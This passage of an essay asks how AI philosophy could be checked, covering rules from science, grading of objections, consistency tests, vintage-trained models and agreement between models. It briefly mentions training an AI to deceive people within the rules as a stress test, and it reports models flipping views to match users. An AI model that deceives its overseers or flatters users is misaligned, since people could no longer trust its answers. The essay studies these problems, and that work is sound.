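4. They train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, and strengthen the rules until it fails.
5. They apply the same rules to philosophy.

Shulman uses an example from science to show that rules can make a large difference. In prestigious journals, perhaps half of the results hold up when other researchers repeat the study. Some journals now decide whether to publish a study before anyone has seen its results, so researchers gain nothing by searching the data for something striking. Shulman says the results of studies accepted this way hold up about as often as they should.

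In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog considers this "Carl plan" arguably the most promising. The blogger sees about a 60% chance that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions, but accepts that the best ways of reasoning about checkable questions may not work best for questions that can't be checked.

Two AI systems could forecast elections, prove theorems and predict experiments equally well, even if one trusts the common intuition that it is wrong to push a man off a bridge to save five others and the other discounts it. Their scores would be identical, so we could not use the second step to choose between them, yet they would give opposite advice.

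A commenter on the essay at Forethought, the research organisation that published it, suggested also asking whether the systems' basic principles seem plausible in themselves. That is sensible, but it brings back the human judgment that the plan was meant to constrain. We also understand how science corrects its mistakes much better than how philosophy does, so it would be surprising if the same rules worked equally well for both. But mathematicians proved theorems long before anyone wrote down the rules of logic they were using, and philosophy may also have a method that nobody has yet described.

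### Questions with right answers inside a dispute

Many philosophical disputes contain smaller questions that can be settled. Shulman's example is the old argument that women should be barred from certain professions because they didn't want to enter them. If women hadn't wanted to enter them, no ban would have been needed. The moral question was about rights, but many people's answers rested on false claims about the world, and AI could check such claims.

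Some questions about Newcomb's problem also have right answers. In 2024 Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about puzzles of this kind. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples from a question set that separates attitudes from capabilities. An attitude question asks whether you should cooperate with an exact copy of yourself when each of you would gain by betraying the other. A capability question asks whether Alice, who is about to face a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should wear a sleep mask. If she would take both boxes when she can see the money but only one when she can't, the predictor will foresee this, so the mask could win her the million.

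A calculation can settle other capability questions. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news about your prospects. If the predictor is right with probability $q$, the theory values the two choices at

$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,q,\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-q)+1{,}000.$$

Taking one box has the higher expected value if $q$ is greater than 0.5005. For a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both. A model's output is wrong if it states that this theory recommends taking both boxes in that case, whichever side is right about the puzzle.

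Proofs can help in a similar way by showing that principles conflict. Suppose we want a group's ranking of three options to match the majority's preference on every pair. If one voter ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and a third C, A, B, then majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so no ranking can match all three. This result is certain, but it doesn't determine what a fair group decision would be.

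A model that fails such questions is a poor guide to the dispute. Passing them is much weaker evidence that a model is a good guide, because decision theorists can all do the calculation above and still disagree about which boxes to take.

Even if a program could check every step of a philosophical argument, as Lean does for a proof, the premises would remain unchecked. Formal logic also allows some steps that hardly anyone would accept. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, tested models on 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. One pattern goes from "2 + 2 does not equal 5" to "if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside". Classical logic accepts this because it counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false. Another goes from "you are obliged to tell the truth" to "you are obliged to tell the truth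 or lie", which is valid in the standard logic of obligation.

The four reasoning models did almost perfectly on standard arguments that are valid by both logic and common sense. When the two differed, the models tended to follow logic, and on arguments like the one about the blue car they matched everyday judgment close to 0% of the time. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step often did better, even when they started from the same base model. Telling the reasoning models to use common sense helped only partly, and two OpenAI models still followed logic about as often as everyday judgment.

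Anyone can download the models tested, so leading commercial models may behave differently. The everyday answers are also disputable, because the researchers supplied them and some of the patterns are controversial among philosophers. Still, the results suggest that training on mathematics and code may make a model tend to follow the form of an argument where a philosopher would question it.

### Grading objections instead of conclusions

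Cooper and colleagues begin by observing that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they disagree about the theory. For example, one objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being, is that it sometimes requires acts that seem clearly wrong. Another is that it breaks down if the total is infinite. A utilitarian can accept that the first objection is more central and that the second is harder to answer. If the utilitarian has limited the theory to finite cases, both sides can also agree that the second objection hardly matters.

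They collected 951 objections to 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and politics. Models wrote about half the objections. Six people, four of them the paper's authors, rated the objections from 0 to 1 for qualities such as strength, clarity and correctness, and gave each an overall score. Cooper rated nearly all the objections.

One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts:

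- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and anyone can report a belief without sharing it. A better objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because if all her beliefs are true, then people ought to do whatever she believes they ought to do. The raters gave this one between 0.95 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9. Its assessment was clear and orderly, but it wrongly claimed that the first premise "smuggles in normative content".

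Several people rated the same 52 objections separately, then discussed them for seven or eight hours, to test how much the ratings depended on the rater. They could change a rating if a reason persuaded them, but not merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, their ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13, depending on the rater. Afterward they differed by 0.06 to 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained. Raters who held opposite views about a conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the objection to it was.

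GPT-5, the best model tested, differed from the final average by 0.17. This comparison somewhat favours the human raters, since their own final ratings were part of the average. The raters were also colleagues and associates. A group with different philosophical training might agree just as closely on different ratings.

Cooper and colleagues also tested whether models could rank objections to the same text. When a model puts two objections in the wrong order, the loss is the difference between their human ratings, so swapping objections rated 0.45 and 0.43 gives a loss of only 0.02. The average loss was 0.173 for random ratings, 0.146 for GPT-4o and 0.080 for GPT-5. Newer and larger models generally did better.

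This partly supports the view that general progress in AI carries over to philosophy. But turning on reasoning made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112, and both changes are small enough to be noise. Cooper and colleagues' best guess is that models learn to reason mainly in mathematics and programming, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. If they're right, this is evidence against the idea that rewarding right answers teaches a general ability to reason. But all the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may have improved.

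The scores may also overstate how well models understand the arguments. The researchers' own long objections were nearly always strong, while those written by models were disproportionately weak, so a model could score fairly well by recognising the style. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, describes earlier research in which experts could tell AI-written philosophy from the work of human philosophers more often than chance, but less reliably than expected. This measures how closely the text resembles philosophy, not whether its arguments are good.

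Bentham's Bulldog suggests having philosophers grade AI systems on their skill in argument, then having the best systems grade the next generation, and so on. This requires each generation to recognise better philosophy than it can produce. Bentham's Bulldog thinks people can do this, as readers of great philosophers do, but another commenter at Forethought thought this was far from obvious. Later generations could also inherit the original graders' blind spots. If those graders all found the bad objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument convincing, they would reward the systems that agreed.

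Even perfect grading of arguments would not guarantee true conclusions, because there can be strong objections to a true theory. A theory can also be false even though nobody has refuted it. *Elements of Computational Philosophy, Vol. I*, by Bricman, Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, points out that a failed search for a counterexample is conclusive only if it was exhaustive. An exhaustive search is easy for a claim of elementary logic about three statements, each true or false, because there are only eight cases to check. Nobody can list every possible objection to a moral theory, so surviving a thousand objections makes it more credible only to the extent that they were likely to expose a mistake.

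### Asking the same question in different ways

Inconsistency reveals mistakes even when nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a model is asked 100 times, in different words, whether it is always wrong to break a promise. If it answers yes 60 times and no 40 times, at least 40 of the answers are wrong. The same arithmetic limited the philosophers to 39%.

Consistency checks also work for probabilities. If a model gives a 70% chance that eating meat is wrong and, in a separate conversation, a 50% chance that it isn't, the two figures add up to 120%. Whatever the right probability is, their errors must total at least 20 percentage points.

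Some models would fail these consistency tests, since they have changed sides on controversial claims after a user took the opposite view. But a model could easily pass by following a simple and terrible theory, such as always favouring whatever its user's government has decided, or always favouring the opposite. Developers could also train a model to be consistent without making it any more likely to be right.

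Comparing answers to related cases is more informative than rewording a single question, but the results are easier to dispute. Many people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but wouldn't push someone in front of it to save five. These answers are inconsistent only if the two cases are alike in every way that matters morally. Philosophers disagree about whether they are, so marking the pair as an error would require assuming that they are.

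Cross-examination can reveal contradictions that a fixed list of questions would miss. Henselmans and colleagues asked models critical questions about moral dilemmas and found that some of the models' defences contradicted themselves or relied on false premises. By design, though, a utilitarian defence and one based on duties could both score highly. The researchers didn't count changing a view under questioning as a failure, because it can be the correct response to a good point.

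Weak defences tended to contain more hedging. Using the score as a reward is therefore risky, because a model might learn to raise it by sounding more certain.

### Models that have never read the answer

Consistency tests and critical questions can expose an error, but passing them is only weak evidence that an answer is true. A record of reaching true conclusions before anyone else would be stronger evidence. Shulman suggests testing whether an AI that knew only what people knew in 1900 could forecast quantum mechanics. Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, proposes training models only on texts from before a certain date, such as 1600, and testing whether they can reach later ideas, such as Newton's laws or probability theory.

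*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a current model to forget what it knows doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially knowledge that bears only indirectly on the question. Researchers have therefore begun to train models from scratch on only older texts. One of the largest, Talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, patents and other texts from 1930 or earlier. Its developers scanned the texts with older software because modern AI tools sometimes insert present-day facts.

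*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes how to test for such leaks. The researchers asked their model about 2,344 historical events from before and after the cut-off date. A correct answer about a later event suggests a leak. They also measured the probability the model assigned to a description of each event together with its year. These probabilities fell around the cut-off date, as they should if the model lacks later knowledge.

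Ideas are harder to trace than events because they don't come with a date. Evans adds that old texts carry "a shadow of the future", because people preserve what later generations care about. A model trained on the surviving books of 1700 would therefore be exposed to a larger share of authors who turned out to be right, and a smaller share of those now forgotten, than a reader at the time.

These models can do some things that nobody could have taught them directly. *Introducing talkie* reports that, after seeing a few examples, vintage models solved some problems in Python, a programming language invented about 60 years after their texts end. In one case, the model had a function that encoded a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

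A similar test in philosophy might check whether a model with no text from after 1930 could find a counterexample to the old theory that knowledge is justified true belief. In one such case, someone glances at a clock that shows noon and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly 12 hours ago. The belief is true and the person had good reason for it, yet few philosophers would call it knowledge. Bertrand Russell published this example in 1948, and such cases later persuaded most philosophers that the theory needed changing. If the model produced a case like this by itself, specialists would recognise its importance at once.

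If a model reached many such insights, that would be real evidence for trusting its conclusions on open questions. But it is hard to find enough of them. The clock example refutes a theory, and philosophers agree on many more refutations than positive answers. In ethics, researchers could ask a model trained on texts up to 1750 whether slavery is wrong. We can be confident of that answer, but some authors had already given it before 1750. On less settled questions, the test would reward a model for agreeing with us even where we are wrong.

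Later discoveries also depend on one another. Shulman points out that training an AI on the correct predictions about quantum mechanics gives it a hint about whether nuclear weapons are possible. Even if researchers found ten independent philosophical insights and a model reached eight of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 44% to 97%.

A failure would also be hard to interpret, because a vintage model that missed an insight might have been trained on too little text. Evans estimates that a model might need 50 trillion words, about 190 times the number of tokens in Talkie's training data. Evans suggests having an early version of the model paraphrase old documents to provide more text, which wouldn't add any new facts.

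### Agreement between models

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests building several AI systems in different ways and trusting them where they agree. Suppose five systems each have a 70% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent. If all five agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^5}{0.7^5+0.3^5}\approx 98.6\%.$$

But models from different companies learn from much of the same text. Suppose that half the time all five repeat the same answer from that text, and that this answer is also right 70% of the time. The rest of the time, they reason independently. When all five agree, they are then right only about 74% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one of them.

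If AI systems are usually wrong, their agreement can make an answer less likely to be true. If five systems each had a 40% chance of being right and made independent mistakes, a unanimous answer would be right only 12% of the time. Researchers can measure how reliable the systems are in science before counting votes, but they can't do this in philosophy, so they can't tell whether five systems agree because they found the truth or because they inherited the same error.

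Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when a question has few possible answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* calculates that two models choosing at random would agree on 34.1% of its questions about Newcomb-like problems. Two models that agreed on half of them would be only about 16 percentage points above chance.

Agreement between AI systems would be more informative if they had learned from separate sources. Evans suggests training one model only on old Western texts and another only on old Chinese texts, to see how ideas might have developed differently. If both models reached the same view about what people owe to strangers, they could not have copied it from the same books. They could still have inherited the same mistake, because humans wrote all the texts.
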